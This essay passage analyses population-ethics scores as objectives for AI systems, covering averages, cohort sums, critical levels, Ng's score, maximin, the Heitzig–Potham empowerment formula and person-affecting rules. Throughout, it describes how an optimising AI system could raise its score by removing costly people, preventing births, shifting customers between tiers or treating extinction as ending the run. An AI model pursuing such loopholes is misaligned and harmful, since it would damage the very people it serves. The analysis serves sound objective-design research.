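In an example that Blackorby and colleagues adapt from Parfit, a parent has a disabled child whose lifetime wellbeing will be 0 without extra resources. The parent can spend those resources on the child, which gives the parent 6 and the child 5, or have a second child and spend them on that child, which gives the parent 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, the ancient Greek mathematician. If his lifetime wellbeing was 4, helping the disabled child gives an average of 5 and having the second child gives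 4. If it was −10, the averages are one third and one half, so having the second child now ranks higher, even though each option affects the family exactly as before.

A defender of averaging can accept this result and maintain that the wellbeing of the ancient Egyptians is morally relevant, as Gustafsson and Spears (2023) note in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*. That would answer the charge of absurdity, but anyone calculating the average would still need to know how many people have ever lived and how well, and Blackorby and colleagues point out that this information is very difficult to get. A theorem in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows that if the past population is large enough, the lifetime average ranks additions much as a critical level set at the past average would. Misjudging the past average would therefore distort the standard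 every new life has to meet.

Gustafsson and Spears have a new objection that doesn't depend on how well ancient Egyptians lived. Suppose there are two equally likely situations. Bob exists in both, but Ann exists in only one, where her wellbeing is 1 under either option. Option A gives Bob 1 if Ann exists and 7 if she doesn't. Option B gives him 9 if Ann exists and 1 if she doesn't. Bob is better off with B, which gives him an even chance of 9 or 1 instead of 7 or 1, and the choice makes no difference to Ann. But the expected average is higher under A, at 4, than under B, at 3.

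A scores higher on the average because Bob's good result counts in full when he is alone and only half when he shares the world with Ann. A system that maximised an expected lifetime average could therefore make a person's prospects worse without removing anyone, by arranging for good results to occur when few other people exist.

### The case for averaging

The strongest argument for the average begins with impartiality. Suppose someone must choose between societies without knowing who they will be, and has an equal chance of being anyone in the society they choose. Their expected satisfaction is then that society's average. The economist John Harsanyi made this argument, and a passage quoted in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* describes the mean of everyone's utilities as "the actuarial value of his uncertain prospects". Adding more people at the same level of satisfaction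 doesn't improve the chooser's prospects, so size alone doesn't make a society better.

John Rawls, who made the same device famous, agreed in part. According to *Rawls and "average utility"* (2011), he thought people choosing under such ignorance would prefer the average to the total, because the total lets a growing population make up for lower satisfaction in individual lives. But he expected them to reject the average too, because they would not want to stake their whole lives on an abstract calculation of odds. They would instead choose principles that protected their liberties and guaranteed a reasonable standard of living.

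Harsanyi's argument supports the lifetime average better than the momentary one, because a person about to receive a random life would care about the whole of it, including how soon it ended. But the argument doesn't protect people who are never born, because the chooser is certain to exist. The chooser would prefer a society at 9, 9 and 9 to one at 9, 9, 9 and 5, because the first carries no risk of being the person at 5. Including the risk of never being born would require a value for never existing. Gustafsson and Spears consider it part of averaging's appeal that it needs no such value, but this also leaves the unborn unprotected.

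Grill gives a different reason. He says people hope that those born in 2100 will have good lives, but not that there will be many of them. An average captures this concern for how a future generation fares as a group. The one notable defender of the ordinary average Grill cites is Pressman (2015), in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*. The total also has critics, including John Q (2026), who argues in *Utilitarianism*, as part of a critique of pro-natalism, that the utilitarian tradition went wrong with Sidgwick.

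### Averaging within birth cohorts

Grill's own proposal, the sum of averages view, tries to keep this appeal while escaping both Early Death and Egyptology. It groups people by when they are born, for example by year, averages the lifetime wellbeing of each group, and adds up the averages:

*V* = *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ

Here *a*₁ is the average lifetime wellbeing of people born in the first year, and so on. The ancient Egyptians have their own terms in the sum, so they don't affect whether a birth today is a gain. Each cohort of Hurka's people with 90,000 units would add 90,000 to the score, so the view gives no reason to let humanity die out.

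Lives must be assigned to years by date of birth, because other ways of assigning them bring Early Death back. Suppose each life counted in every year it lasted. Grill imagines one person who lives to 80 with a lifetime wellbeing of 90, and another who either lives to 80 with 50 or dies at 70 with 48. If both live to 80, the average is 70 in each of 80 years, for a score of 5,600. If the second person dies at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the last ten, for a score of 5,730. The earlier death makes that person's life worse but raises the score by 130. Assigning lives to the year of death, or to the midpoint of a life, has the same defect. A birth date stays fixed whatever happens later, so dying sooner can't move a person into a different group.

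The view does reward preventing births below the cohort's average. The earlier formula for an average applies to each cohort separately, with the cohort's size and average in place of the whole population's. In a cohort with lives of 90, 90, 90 and 50, preventing the last one raises the average from 80 to 90. If all the freed resources go to people in the same cohort, the removal threshold is the cohort's average. The reward stops only when one person is left, since an empty cohort adds nothing. Grill acknowledges an extreme case in which one happy person is alive at a time and clones herself on her deathbed. He suggests that a separate value for having enough people could address this.

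Even if cohorts are fixed by date of birth, the score can reward an early death when resources pass from a larger cohort to a smaller one. Suppose someone in a cohort of 200 has 10 points of satisfaction still to come, and the resources they need could instead give a total of 6 points to people in a cohort of 100. Their death would lower the score by 10/200, or 0.05, and the transfer would raise it by 6/100, or 0.06. The score would rise even though people lose 4 points in total.

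Grill considers it implausible that efforts to help living people should favor those born in smaller cohorts. He concludes that averaging is appropriate only for future people whose lives will be good, and that existing people and future people with bad lives must count in some other way. A designer whose system serves living people would therefore need a rule for them in addition to Grill's.

He also accepts that adding up cohorts makes a long history valuable even if life in it is poor. By his arithmetic, 5 billion years at a wellbeing of 1 are worth as much as 5 million years at 1,000.

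### The reply to Grill

Tarsney and colleagues argue that Grill's view avoids the literal Egyptology objection but not similar ones. A woman in ancient Mesoamerica could not have known how her contemporaries in Egypt were doing, yet on Grill's view their prosperity could make it bad for her to have a child with a good life. If animals count, a couple might have reason to avoid conceiving in a year when periodical cicadas hatch, so that their child would belong to a smaller cohort. For people in distant galaxies, the order of births can depend on the observer's motion, so the score could too.

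They also doubt that the view captures Grill's main intuition, that an extra unexceptional life has no value either way. Under his formula, such a life is neutral only if it is exactly at the cohort's average, and it has positive value if it is slightly above and negative value if it is slightly below.

Their most serious objection is a case with three people. In outcome A, two people with lifetime wellbeing of 31 and 21 are born in the first period, and a third with 11 is born in the second. The averages for the two periods are 26 and 11, which add up to a score of 37. In outcome B, the person with 21 is born in the second period instead, and everybody is one point worse off. The first period has one person at 30 and the second has people at 20 and 10, so the averages are 30 and 15 and the score is 45.

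The same three people exist in both outcomes and all of them are worse off in B, but B scores higher. The person who moves was below average in the first period and is above average in the second, so the move raises both averages. An ordinary lifetime average would fall from 21 to 20, and a total from 63 to 60. Grill's restriction to future people with good lives doesn't avoid this result, because all three could be future people with good lives. Even if a person born at a different time would be a different person, the view would still prefer lives of 30, 20 and 10 to lives of 31, 21 and 11.

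Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to any score that adds up group averages, unless everybody is in one group or each person is in their own. The problem arises wherever people can belong to different groups in different outcomes. Suppose a company scores its system on the sum of average satisfaction in two service tiers, and the system decides which tier each customer joins. If the premium tier has customers with satisfaction levels of 31 and 21 and the basic tier has one at 11, moving the customer at 21 to the basic tier would raise the score from 37 to 47. The system could then lower all three customers' satisfaction by a point and still score 45. Fixing each customer's tier in advance would prevent this, but the system could still gain by driving away whoever was below average in their tier.

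## Comparing total, critical-level and worst-off-first scores

Adding up the averages of separate groups can reward making everyone worse off, so a designer might prefer to give up averaging. The main alternatives are a total, a total with a critical level, and a score that puts the worst-off first. Philosophers compare these scores by testing them against axioms, which are general conditions on how to rank populations with different sizes and members. Four of these axioms directly concern births.

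### Four axioms about births

In all four, zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and people can fall below zero.

The mere addition principle holds that adding people with lives worth living never makes a population worse if everybody else fares the same. A score that satisfies it never rewards an AI merely for preventing a good life. The average score and a critical-level score with the level set at 6 both violate the principle, because they rank a population with satisfaction levels of 9, 9 and 9 above one with 9, 9, 9 and 5. Greaves finds it puzzling, at least at first sight, that adding people who are glad to be alive and hurt nobody could make things worse, but reports that many are willing on reflection to give up the principle.

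The negative expansion principle, the counterpart for bad lives, requires that adding people below zero make a population worse if everyone else fares the same. No score should therefore reward creating miserable people. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, two people have levels of 6 and −14, for an average of −4. Adding a third person at −2 raises the average to about −3.3, so the average rewards a birth that is bad for the person born and helps nobody else.

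Independence from unaffected lives means that the ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on people who fare equally well in both, or on whether those people exist. Blackorby and colleagues imagine humans who settle on a planet of a distant star and lose all contact with Earth. If the colonists ranked their options by an average over everyone, they would need to know how many people live on Earth and how well off they are, even though the colonists can't affect them. The Egyptology objection applies the same reasoning to the dead. If a score satisfies independence, its removal threshold doesn't depend on how strangers fare. Without independence, a score shared by several hospitals might reward one of them for refusing a patient only because patients elsewhere are doing well.

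The last axiom is that a score should avoid the sadistic conclusion. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius, 2000) defines this as the claim that adding people with welfare below zero can be better than adding people with welfare above it, with everybody else unaffected. Suppose there are three people at 9, and a system can add either eight people at 5 or one person at −1. The average would be 6.1 with the eight and 6.5 with the one, so average satisfaction ranks adding the miserable life higher. A critical level of 6 gives the same ranking, because the eight people lower the score by 8 and the one person lowers it by only 7. Such a score can reward a system for preventing several good births even when doing so causes a wretched one.

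| Score | Mere addition | Negative expansion | Independence | Avoids the sadistic conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Average | No | No | No | No |
| Critical-level (level above zero) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Variable-value (Ng) | No | No | No | No |
| Maximin | No | In part | No | Yes |

Maximin never rewards adding someone below zero, but if somebody is already at −14, adding a person at −2 doesn't change the lowest level, so the score stays the same. It fails independence for a similar reason. If one person is very badly off and nobody can help them, all the options tie.

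The first and last columns nearly match. Franz and Spears (2020), in *Mere Addition is equivalent to avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion*, give weak conditions under which the two columns must match exactly. They differ only for maximin, so maximin must break one of those conditions, presumably because many small losses can never outweigh one larger loss under it.

The total satisfies all four axioms. Its well-known drawback is the repugnant conclusion, a pressure to add people even if their lives are barely worth living. But the axioms only compare outcomes in which everybody else fares the same, whereas removing a person usually frees resources. They constrain the removal threshold but not net contribution, so a score can satisfy them and still count what other people gain from those resources. This is why the total can rise from 48 to 52 when the high-upkeep person in the earlier example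 disappears.

### What a critical level costs

A critical-level score doesn't protect people whose net contribution is above zero but below the critical level, though the designer knows that level in advance. Setting the level at zero would protect them, but *Revisiting variable-value population principles* points out that a critical-level score avoids the repugnant conclusion only if the level is positive.

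Arrhenius shows two serious problems with a positive critical level, and a level of 6 illustrates both. First, the score can rank a world of torment above a world in which every life is worth living. Ten people at −50 score −560, while 600 people at 5 score −600. Second, the score can fall when everything seems to improve. Two people at 2 score −8. If they rise to 4 and have four children who also live at 4, the six score −12, even though the total and the average have both risen and all six are better off than the original two were.

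Greaves describes the choice of level as a dilemma. A low level brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion, except that the lives are barely above the level rather than barely worth living, and a high level makes the sadistic cases worse. Blackorby and colleagues know of these problems and still defend a positive level. They prove that no score meeting some basic conditions can satisfy all four of these requirements: avoid the repugnant conclusion, avoid ranking worlds of torment above large worlds of good lives, never reward adding bad lives, and ignore how well unaffected people fare. They give up the second requirement. Some other scores they examine satisfy it but violate the fourth, which is called independence.

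### A compromise that weakens as the population grows

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a variable-value score that behaves much like a total when few people exist and much like an average when many do. It multiplies the average, *A*, by a function of the number of people, *n*:

*f*(*n*) × *A*, where *f*(*n*) = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ⁻¹

The constant *k* lies between 0 and 1. With *k* = 0.9, the second person adds 0.9 to *f*, the third adds 0.81, and so on, and *f* never reaches 10. Once *f* is close to 10, adding people hardly raises it, so only the average matters.

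For the four people at 9, 9, 9 and 5, the score is 27.5. It would be 24.4 if the fourth person had never been born and the others fared the same, so removing that person lowers the score. But the result depends on population size. With *k* = 0.9, removing someone raises the score if their satisfaction is below 19 percent of the average among four people, 70 percent among twenty and 93 percent among forty. A developer could therefore test such a score on a few users, find that removal doesn't raise it, and then release the system to a population where it does.

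Even among four people, Ng's score gives limited protection against removal. Removing the unresponsive person from the earlier example, whose net contribution is about 7 percent of the average, raises the score from 45.5 to 46.9. But the score stops rewarding removal long before one person is left. With 100 units of resources and only ordinary people, it is highest at twelve people, whereas the average is highest at one and the total grows without limit as people are added.

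Arrhenius gives a case in which Ng's score reaches the sadistic conclusion. The case starts with one person at 100 and *k* = 0.9. Adding two people at 1 brings the score to about 92, while adding one person at −1 brings it to about 94. Ng accepted that his score breaks mere addition, but thought that a *k* close to 1 would preserve the principle in the more compelling cases. Arrhenius replies that, for any *k*, the score still breaks the principle if the population is large enough or the added life's positive welfare is low enough.

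The philosopher Theodore Sider described a variant that satisfies mere addition and also avoids the repugnant conclusion. It discounts people one by one, starting from the best-off, so each further person with a good life adds a little less. Greaves illustrates the problem with two people, Jim at 100 and Bob at 20. Moving 40 points from Jim to Bob would leave both at 60 but lower the score, because Jim's points get more weight. A system with this objective would gain by moving Bob's resources to Jim, though not by leaving Bob's good life out of the count. Sider rejected the view for this reason.

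### How a large background changes the average

An average behaves differently when the system can affect only a small part of the population it covers. Christian Tarsney and Teruji Thomas work out how in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. Suppose *Z* people will fare the same whatever the system does, and their average is *c*. Another *x* people, whose satisfaction adds up to *T*, are the ones the system can affect. The average over everyone is then

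*c* + (*T* − *xc*) / (*Z* + *x*)

The numerator is the critical-level score of the affected people, with the critical level set at *c*. If *Z* is much larger than *x*, the denominator hardly differs between options, so the option with the higher critical-level score also has the higher average. Tarsney and Thomas prove that Ng's score and others like it also come to rank options this way when *Z* is large enough.

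The removal threshold therefore settles at the background average. In the earlier example, which had no background population, each removal raised the score until one person was left. Suppose instead that the four people live among a vast number of others whose average satisfaction is 5. Removing the unresponsive person still raises the score. Removing one of the three ordinary people would then lower total satisfaction by 9.5 points, which is more than 5, so removal stops at three people. With a background average of 12, one more person would be removed, leaving two.

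If the background average is zero and the background population is large enough, removing the unresponsive person lowers the overall average, because that person's net contribution is slightly positive. A background of 52 unaffected people is enough for this, while with 51, removal still raises the overall average slightly.

How much protection this gives in practice depends on whose lives the average includes. Tarsney and Thomas put the number of humans who have ever lived at around 100 billion, and conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. They think the average welfare of all these lives would be close to zero, and plausibly a little below it, because most wild animals die young. An average that included them all would act almost like a total. It would protect nearly everyone with a positive net contribution, but also reward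 creating some people whose lives are slightly bad.

The convergence result may rescue a philosopher's average over all of history, but it does little for an average over the people a system serves. A customer satisfaction score leaves out past lives, such as those of extinct mammals, so only other customers can be the background. When a company's system decides whether to keep one customer out of a million, the other 999,999 are the background, and the threshold is their average. When the system chooses a policy that affects all the customers, no background remains to keep the threshold fixed.

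Even the philosopher's average can lose its chief advantage over the total, which is that it avoids the repugnant conclusion. Tarsney and Thomas show that, given a large background population with an average of zero, this score can rank adding a huge number of lives barely worth living above adding a smaller number of excellent ones. If the background average is above zero, it can rank adding people in torment above adding enough people whose lives are poor but worth living.

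A defender of the average could reply that only people whom our actions can still affect should count. Tarsney and Thomas answer with two planners, one acting after the other, who each average over the people still to come. The first must create either one person at 0, who will be gone before the second planner acts, or one person at −1, who will still be there. The second can then create three people at 5 or one person at 6. If the first planner creates the person at 0, the second will choose the one person at 6, because 6 beats an average of 5. If the first creates the person at −1, the second will choose the three people at 5, for an average of 3.5 instead of 2.5. The first planner foresees this and creates the person at −1, because that gives an average of 3.5, while creating the person at 0 would lead to an average of 3. Yet both planners would have preferred the person at 0 followed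 by the three at 5. An AI system that replans every day over its future users could face the same conflict between one day's plan and the next.

### When concern for the worst-off makes removal pay more

Maximin protects people who are hard to satisfy as long as they stay in the population. In the example with three ordinary people, one unresponsive person and 100 units, the worst-off person does best when everyone is equally satisfied, at 8.7 points each. The unresponsive person needs 75 of the units to reach that level. If that person is gone, the other three have 17.3 points each, so the maximin score doubles.

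Removing the unresponsive person therefore doubles the maximin score, a gain of 8.7 points, compared with a gain of 4.1 under an average. Maximin gives that person three quarters of the budget, which becomes available to everyone else after the removal. Removing an ordinary person would raise the score only from 8.7 to 9.0. The gain from removing the person the rule helps most is more than twenty times larger.

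Less extreme rules can have a similar fault. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* examines a score, set out by Asheim and Zuber in 2014, that multiplies the worst-off person's satisfaction by a number β below 1, the next person's by β², and so on. Suppose β is 0.9 and 66 people each have a satisfaction of 100. Adding a person at 99.9 lowers the score, because the newcomer is now the worst-off and gets the largest weight, and the extra term at the end of the sum is too small to make up for it. When the existing population is large, a new person must be about as satisfied as its best-off member to raise the score. Tarsney and Thomas call one consequence the "Snobbish Conclusion" and think it crazy.

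Giving priority to the worst-off doesn't have to work like this. Suppose a score adds up the square roots of people's satisfaction, so that an extra point counts for more when a person has less. The best division then gives the unresponsive person 13.8 units, instead of the 3.6 they get under the plain total. Removing that person lowers the score by 11 percent, compared with 2 percent for the plain total. Removing the high-upkeep person raises the square-root score only if their upkeep exceeds about 58 of the 100 units, whereas it raises the plain total once upkeep exceeds 25.

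Priority weightings differ in what a badly off person adds to the sum. A square root is zero at zero and positive above it, so a person with any satisfaction adds something. A weighting that is negative for badly off people, as a logarithm is below 1, introduces a critical level, and including anyone below that level lowers the score.

### A published AI objective under the same test

The objective that Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, put forward in August has this second form. It concerns people's power to reach their goals, whatever those goals may be, and it aims to stop AI systems from disempowering people. Heitzig and Potham measure a person's power, *I*, in bits. Someone who can attain any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits, and someone who can choose between two has 1 bit. The power of all humans at a given time combines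 into

*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

where the sum runs over the humans and ξ (xi) sets how much priority the least powerful get. The AI system tries to raise a long-run version of *P*, though it stops short of maximising it outright.

The score strongly protects everyone in the sum. Heitzig and Potham prove that when ξ is 3, no increase in the power of seven people who start with 1 bit each can make up for reducing another person's power from 1 bit to 0. They also expect the system to divide resources equally in most cases.

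But each person's term in the sum lowers the score, *P*. The term shrinks as the person gains power but never reaches zero, so adding any human with finite power lowers *P*. Heitzig and Potham adopt as an axiom the limiting case, in which adding an all-powerful human leaves *P* unchanged. The critical level is effectively infinite, and dropping a person from the sum raises *P* as much as making that person all-powerful.

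Heitzig and Potham don't calculate what happens when the set of humans changes, but their formula can be applied to an invented example. With ξ = 1 and four people who have 3, 3, 3 and 1 bits of power, *P* is 0.19. If the weakest person drops out of the sum, *P* rises to 1.42. If that person stays in the sum with zero bits, *P* falls to −0.46. A death could therefore raise or lower *P*, depending on whether the programmers remove the dead person from the sum.

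In the paper, the set of humans is given, so the system can't raise its score by removing people from it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that problems of population ethics, and of identifying who counts as human, are likely to arise in very large settings. Any system that ran for decades would need some rule for births and deaths. Keeping the dead in the sum at zero bits would penalize deaths, but it would also strengthen the reward for preventing births, since each person born would eventually be counted at zero permanently.

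Each further moment in which people have finite power also lowers the long-run score. For four people with 3 bits each over a very long run, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step and the other parameters at 1, the long-run score is −5.6. If all four lose all their power at once and the model goes on counting them, the score falls to −8.6, as one would hope. But if the model treats that loss as the end of the run, the score is −2, which is better than if they had kept their power. Anyone building such a system would have to make sure that the calculation continued after human extinction.

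### What the impossibility theorems imply

Each of these scores has a serious fault, and Arrhenius proves that any complete ranking based only on people's welfare must have one. He shows that no such ranking can meet all six of his conditions. It must avoid the repugnant conclusion and the sadistic conclusion. It must never rank an unequal population above a perfectly equal one of the same size with a higher average. If everyone in one population is better off than everyone in another of the same size, the first must be better. If adding some people who are worse off than the existing ones is bad, adding more people at still lower levels must be at least as bad. Finally, there must be some number of excellent lives that, together with one slightly bad life, are at least as good as an equally large population of lives barely worth living.

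The proof builds a circle of five populations. It uses four very low but positive levels of welfare, numbered 1 to 4, with 4 the highest.

| Population | Who is in it | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone at level 2 | Same size, perfectly equal, higher average |
| 2 | Some excellent lives and a great many at level 1 | Adding good lives can't be worse than adding a bad one |
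| 3 | The same excellent lives and one slightly bad life | Enough excellent lives outweigh one slightly bad life |
| 4 | Fewer excellent lives and some at level 4 | See below |
| 5 | The same excellent lives as in 4 and a great many at level 3 | Better than population 1: same size, and everyone is above level 2 |

The excellent lives alone are at least as good as population 5, since otherwise a large enough population of barely good lives would be better than them. The step from population 4 to population 5 then depends on whether adding the people at level 4 makes the outcome worse. If it doesn't, population 4 is at least as good as population 5. If it does, adding more people at level 3 must make the outcome worse by at least as much. The ranking is then contradictory, because population 1 is both at least as good as population 5 and worse than it.

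Every score must have at least one unwelcome implication. The total score implies the repugnant conclusion, and the average, critical-level and Ng scores imply the sadistic conclusion. Sider's variant favours inequality. Under maximin, no number of excellent lives can make up for one slightly bad one.

An objective doesn't have to reward preventing good lives. The total satisfies all four axioms about births, and Greaves notes that accepting the repugnant conclusion and its close relatives avoids every impossibility theorem so far. Some philosophers defend accepting the conclusion by arguing that the intuition against it comes from bias. A designer who worries mainly about removal may find favoring too many people the easiest fault to accept, especially if the system can't create people. The total can also reward removing high-upkeep people, which is a separate problem that the theorem doesn't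 address.

Serving a small population doesn't necessarily avoid the theorem's bad cases. The repugnant conclusion requires a huge population, but the larger population in the sadistic example above had only eleven people. Replacing judgments of better and worse with rules about what one ought to choose doesn't help either, since Greaves reports that Arrhenius has proved similar theorems for such rules.

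*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) applies the theorem to AI systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as software that allocates doctors' time and laboratory tests. Eckersley argues that such systems should not have an objective function in the strict sense, one that ranks every pair of outcomes. Learning the objective from human choices wouldn't avoid the problem, because a network that gives every outcome a single number still ranks them all. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build one of the bad conclusions into a system explicitly when there is so little agreement about which to accept.

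He proposes objectives that can either leave some pairs of outcomes unranked or express degrees of confidence about which is better. For objectives that leave pairs unranked, he proves that at least two comparisons in a cycle like Arrhenius's must be uncertain. If only one were, the others would together imply its ranking. Arrhenius had already agreed that his proof needs a complete ranking, but he doubted that anyone who cares only about welfare has a good reason to call populations incomparable when their members' welfare can be compared.

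Eckersley's argument supports leaving some comparisons open, but it doesn't identify which ones. A ranking could leave Arrhenius's five populations unranked and still place 9, 9 and 9 above 9, 9, 9 and 5. The system also needs a rule for options its ranking doesn't compare. Eckersley lists doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random, treating the options as equal and searching for a better one, and calls none of them ideal. Doing nothing keeps a patient already registered with a hospital but may turn away one waiting for admission. If the system treats the options as equal, a small saving in cost could decide the matter.

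## Deciding whose interests count: what person-affecting rules reward

Total, average and critical-level scores all assign a value to adding a person, even when that person affects nobody else. Person-affecting views start from the idea that a good life that never begins is no loss to anyone. An AI system with a person-affecting objective should, in principle, have no reason to create people or to prevent their creation, and would try to benefit the people there are. Whether it behaves this way depends on how the designer decides who those people are.

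### The case for person-affecting views

*The Welfare Economics of Population* (Broome, 1996) describes a couple who would neither gain nor lose by having a child, and who decide against it for some unimportant reason. The child would almost certainly have had a good life and harmed nobody. Few people think the couple did anything wrong, yet a total score counts their decision as a loss. Broome finds the same attitude among economists, who almost never include the wellbeing of a young person's future children and grandchildren when they value saving that person's life.

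Jan Narveson gave two arguments for this attitude in 1967. First, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because then never existing would be worse for that person, and someone who never exists has no level of wellbeing. Second, if people have a duty to promote wellbeing, they presumably owe it to those whose wellbeing is at stake. But nobody can owe a person a duty to bring them into existence, because breaking it would fail no one.

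Another argument against using a total is that it treats people as containers for satisfaction. Suppose a patient has 20 points of satisfaction still to come, and the patient's death would free resources for the birth of a child who will have 25. The death would raise the total by 5. On a person-affecting view, the patient loses 20 points and the child's 25 don't offset this loss. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, connects this with Rawls's complaint that total utilitarianism fails to respect "the plurality of distinct persons". On this view, one person's good is a different thing from another's, so a designer can't treat them as interchangeable.

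Death therefore looks different from a birth that never happens. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* points out that many who see no value in creating happy people still value existing people's continued lives, because death thwarts interests those people already have. A person-affecting score can also count exclusion as a loss, since the excluded person still exists.

If a person-affecting score counts death as a loss but adds up gains and losses among the people who count, it still rewards ending a life when the others would gain more from the freed resources than the person would lose. A lifetime average rewards an early death under the same condition, and both scores put the same people at risk, those who need a lot of resources.

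The table lists five rules for deciding whose interests count, on the assumption that the designer then adds up those people's satisfaction.

| Who or what counts | Preventing a good life pays if | Once the person is born | Ending a life pays if |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive at a set date | The birth would cost those people anything | Anyone born later is unprotected | Others on the list gain more than the person loses, or the person isn't on the list and uses resources |
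| People who exist whatever the system does | The birth would cost those people anything | The person counts fully | Others gain more than the person loses |
| Whoever actually exists | It depends on what the system does | The person counts fully | Others gain more than the person loses |
| Existing people, and new lives only if bad | The birth would cost others anything, or risks a bad life | The person counts fully | Others gain more than the person loses |
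| Frustrated preferences only | The person would have any frustrated preference | Only the person's frustrations count | It avoids more frustration than it causes |

### People alive at a set date

A designer could list everyone alive on 1 January and tell the system to raise the total satisfaction of the people on the list. This rule reflects what philosophers call presentism, the view that only people who exist now matter. Greaves reports that presentism has few, if any, serious defenders, but it is probably the easiest person-affecting rule to write into software.

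Three ordinary people on the list share 100 units of resources and have 17.3 points each, as in the earlier example, for a total of 52. A fourth ordinary person is then born, and the law requires equal shares, so everyone now gets 25 units and has 15 points. The four together have 60 points, but the score counts only the three on the list, who have 45. The birth therefore lowers the score by 7, even though the child is as easy to satisfy as anyone else. In the formula for net contribution, *s* − λ*r*, the child's *s* doesn't count, which leaves only −λ*r*, so anyone outside the list who uses resources lowers the score.

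If the law allowed it, the system would gain by giving the child nothing. The child's death would also return the score to 52. Greaves tests presentism on two futures with the same number of people, none of them born yet. Everyone has a blissful life in one future and a hellish life in the other, and presentism ranks the two as equally good.

A milder version gives people outside the list a reduced weight. The economist Partha Dasgupta proposed such a theory, in which existing people have a weight of 1 and possible people have a weight *t* between 0 and 1. In the example, the birth raises the score if *t* is above about 0.46, because the child's 15 points, multiplied by *t*, must exceed the 7 points that the others lose.

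The designer could instead update the list whenever someone is born. That would protect the child from then on, but the system's aims would change at the birth. Broome describes two parents who have one child and might have another. One plan would give the four people levels of 4, 4, 6 and 1, with the second child at 1, and another would give everyone a level of 4. Before the second child exists, the first plan is better for the people who count, by 14 points to 12. Afterwards, the second plan is better, by 16 to 15. A system that updated its list at each birth would therefore have a reason to commit beforehand to neglecting the child.

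Dasgupta's answer is a two-stage procedure. The family first finds the best plan for each possible population, judged by that population's own weights, and then existing people choose among those plans. The plan that neglects the second child is eliminated at the first stage, because a family of four would reject it. Broome likes the results but doubts the reasoning. Dasgupta compares possible people to outsiders, who have a weaker claim on a family than its members do. Broome thinks someone who doesn't exist has no claim at all, so a reduced weight misdescribes the situation.

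### People who exist whatever the system does

Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whichever option the decision-maker chooses. The philosopher David Heyd has advocated it, and Peter Singer has discussed it sympathetically.

A child whose birth the system can't prevent counts fully under this rule. Suppose a system that plans care during pregnancy has two options. The first gives the mother 50 points and the child 90, and the second gives the mother 51 and the child 10. The first wins by 140 to 61. Now suppose the system is planning before conception and has a third option, advising against having the child. The child now exists in only two of the three options, so the rule ignores the child's points, and the second option beats the first by 51 to 50. Adding the third option makes the 80-point difference in the child's wellbeing irrelevant, even if the system never chooses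 it.

Greaves uses a case with this structure to show that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on what other options are available. So as an AI system becomes able to do more, the interests of fewer future people count. A system with some influence over every couple's decision to have children could ignore the interests of the whole next generation.

Under a person-affecting rule that counts only people who will exist whatever the system does, the system might exclude future children just by changing when couples have them. Parfit argued that a child conceived years later would be a different child. If so, a policy on housing or working hours that leads couples to wait will change who exists, and the resulting children won't count until they are born. By then, the plans that shape their lives may already be in place.

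### Whoever actually exists

Actualism counts everyone who exists now or will in fact exist later. Greaves calls it perhaps the most popular of the three rules that divide people into those who matter and those who don't. It protects future people better than presentism does, but the system's own decision determines which future people will exist and therefore count.

Suppose a child would have 80 points of wellbeing and would lower the parents' wellbeing by 5. If the system brings about the birth, the child is actual, and the outcome is 75 points better than the alternative. If it prevents the birth, only the parents are actual, and the outcome is 5 points better than the alternative. Either choice is therefore right under a rule that counts only actual people.

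If a child would have a bad life, either choice the system makes about the birth can turn out to be wrong. Suppose the child would have −50 and the parents would gain 5. If the system prevents the birth, the parents are the only people who exist, and they lose out on 5 points. If it allows the birth, the combined total for parents and child is 45 points lower than if it had prevented it, counting nonexistence as zero for the child.

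A designer therefore can't calculate the reward for a decision without first knowing which decision the system will make. The designer could instead wait until after the decision and measure the satisfaction of whoever exists then. Adding up those measurements gives an ordinary total, which rewards creating satisfied people. Dividing that total by the number of people gives an average, which again rewards removing people who are hard to satisfy.

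### Bad lives count and good lives do not

Most people who are neutral about creating happy people are not neutral about creating miserable ones. Broome's couple would do wrong to have a child if a genetic defect would make the child's short life nothing but pain. The procreation asymmetry is the view that it is wrong, other things being equal, to create a person with a miserable life, and that it is permissible not to create a person with a good life.

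The asymmetry needs an explanation, because the miserable child doesn't exist yet either. The philosopher Johann Frick, quoted in *Against conditional beneficence*, says that a person's interests can give a reason against an outcome only if the person exists in that outcome. On this view, the miserable child's interests can count against creating the child, who would then exist to suffer. The happy child's interests can't count against not creating the child, who would then never exist.

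To turn this into a score, a designer might give every good new life a value of zero and every bad one its actual negative value. The difficulty is that nobody knows in advance how a life will go. Suppose a child has a 99 percent chance of a life at +80 and a 1 percent chance of a life at −50. The child's expected wellbeing is

0.99 × 80 + 0.01 × (−50) = 78.7

The asymmetric score leaves out the first term, so the birth counts as a loss of 0.5. Raising the +80 to +8,000 would not change that loss. Since every birth carries some risk of a bad life, every birth lowers the score unless existing people benefit enough to offset this. If another child's risk of a life at −50 is 10 percent, preventing that birth improves the score by ten times as much, so the reward is greatest for preventing the births of people who are likely to be hard to satisfy.

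One could apply the asymmetry to each child's prospects instead of to the possible outcomes. A prospect worth +78.7 is good, so the birth would count as neutral. But among a million such births, about 10,000 people would have lives worth −50, and the score would include no loss for any of them. This approach also assumes that the unlucky children had the same prospects as the lucky ones. If the risk is a genetic condition that only some embryos have, a child with the condition may never have had a chance of a life worth +80.

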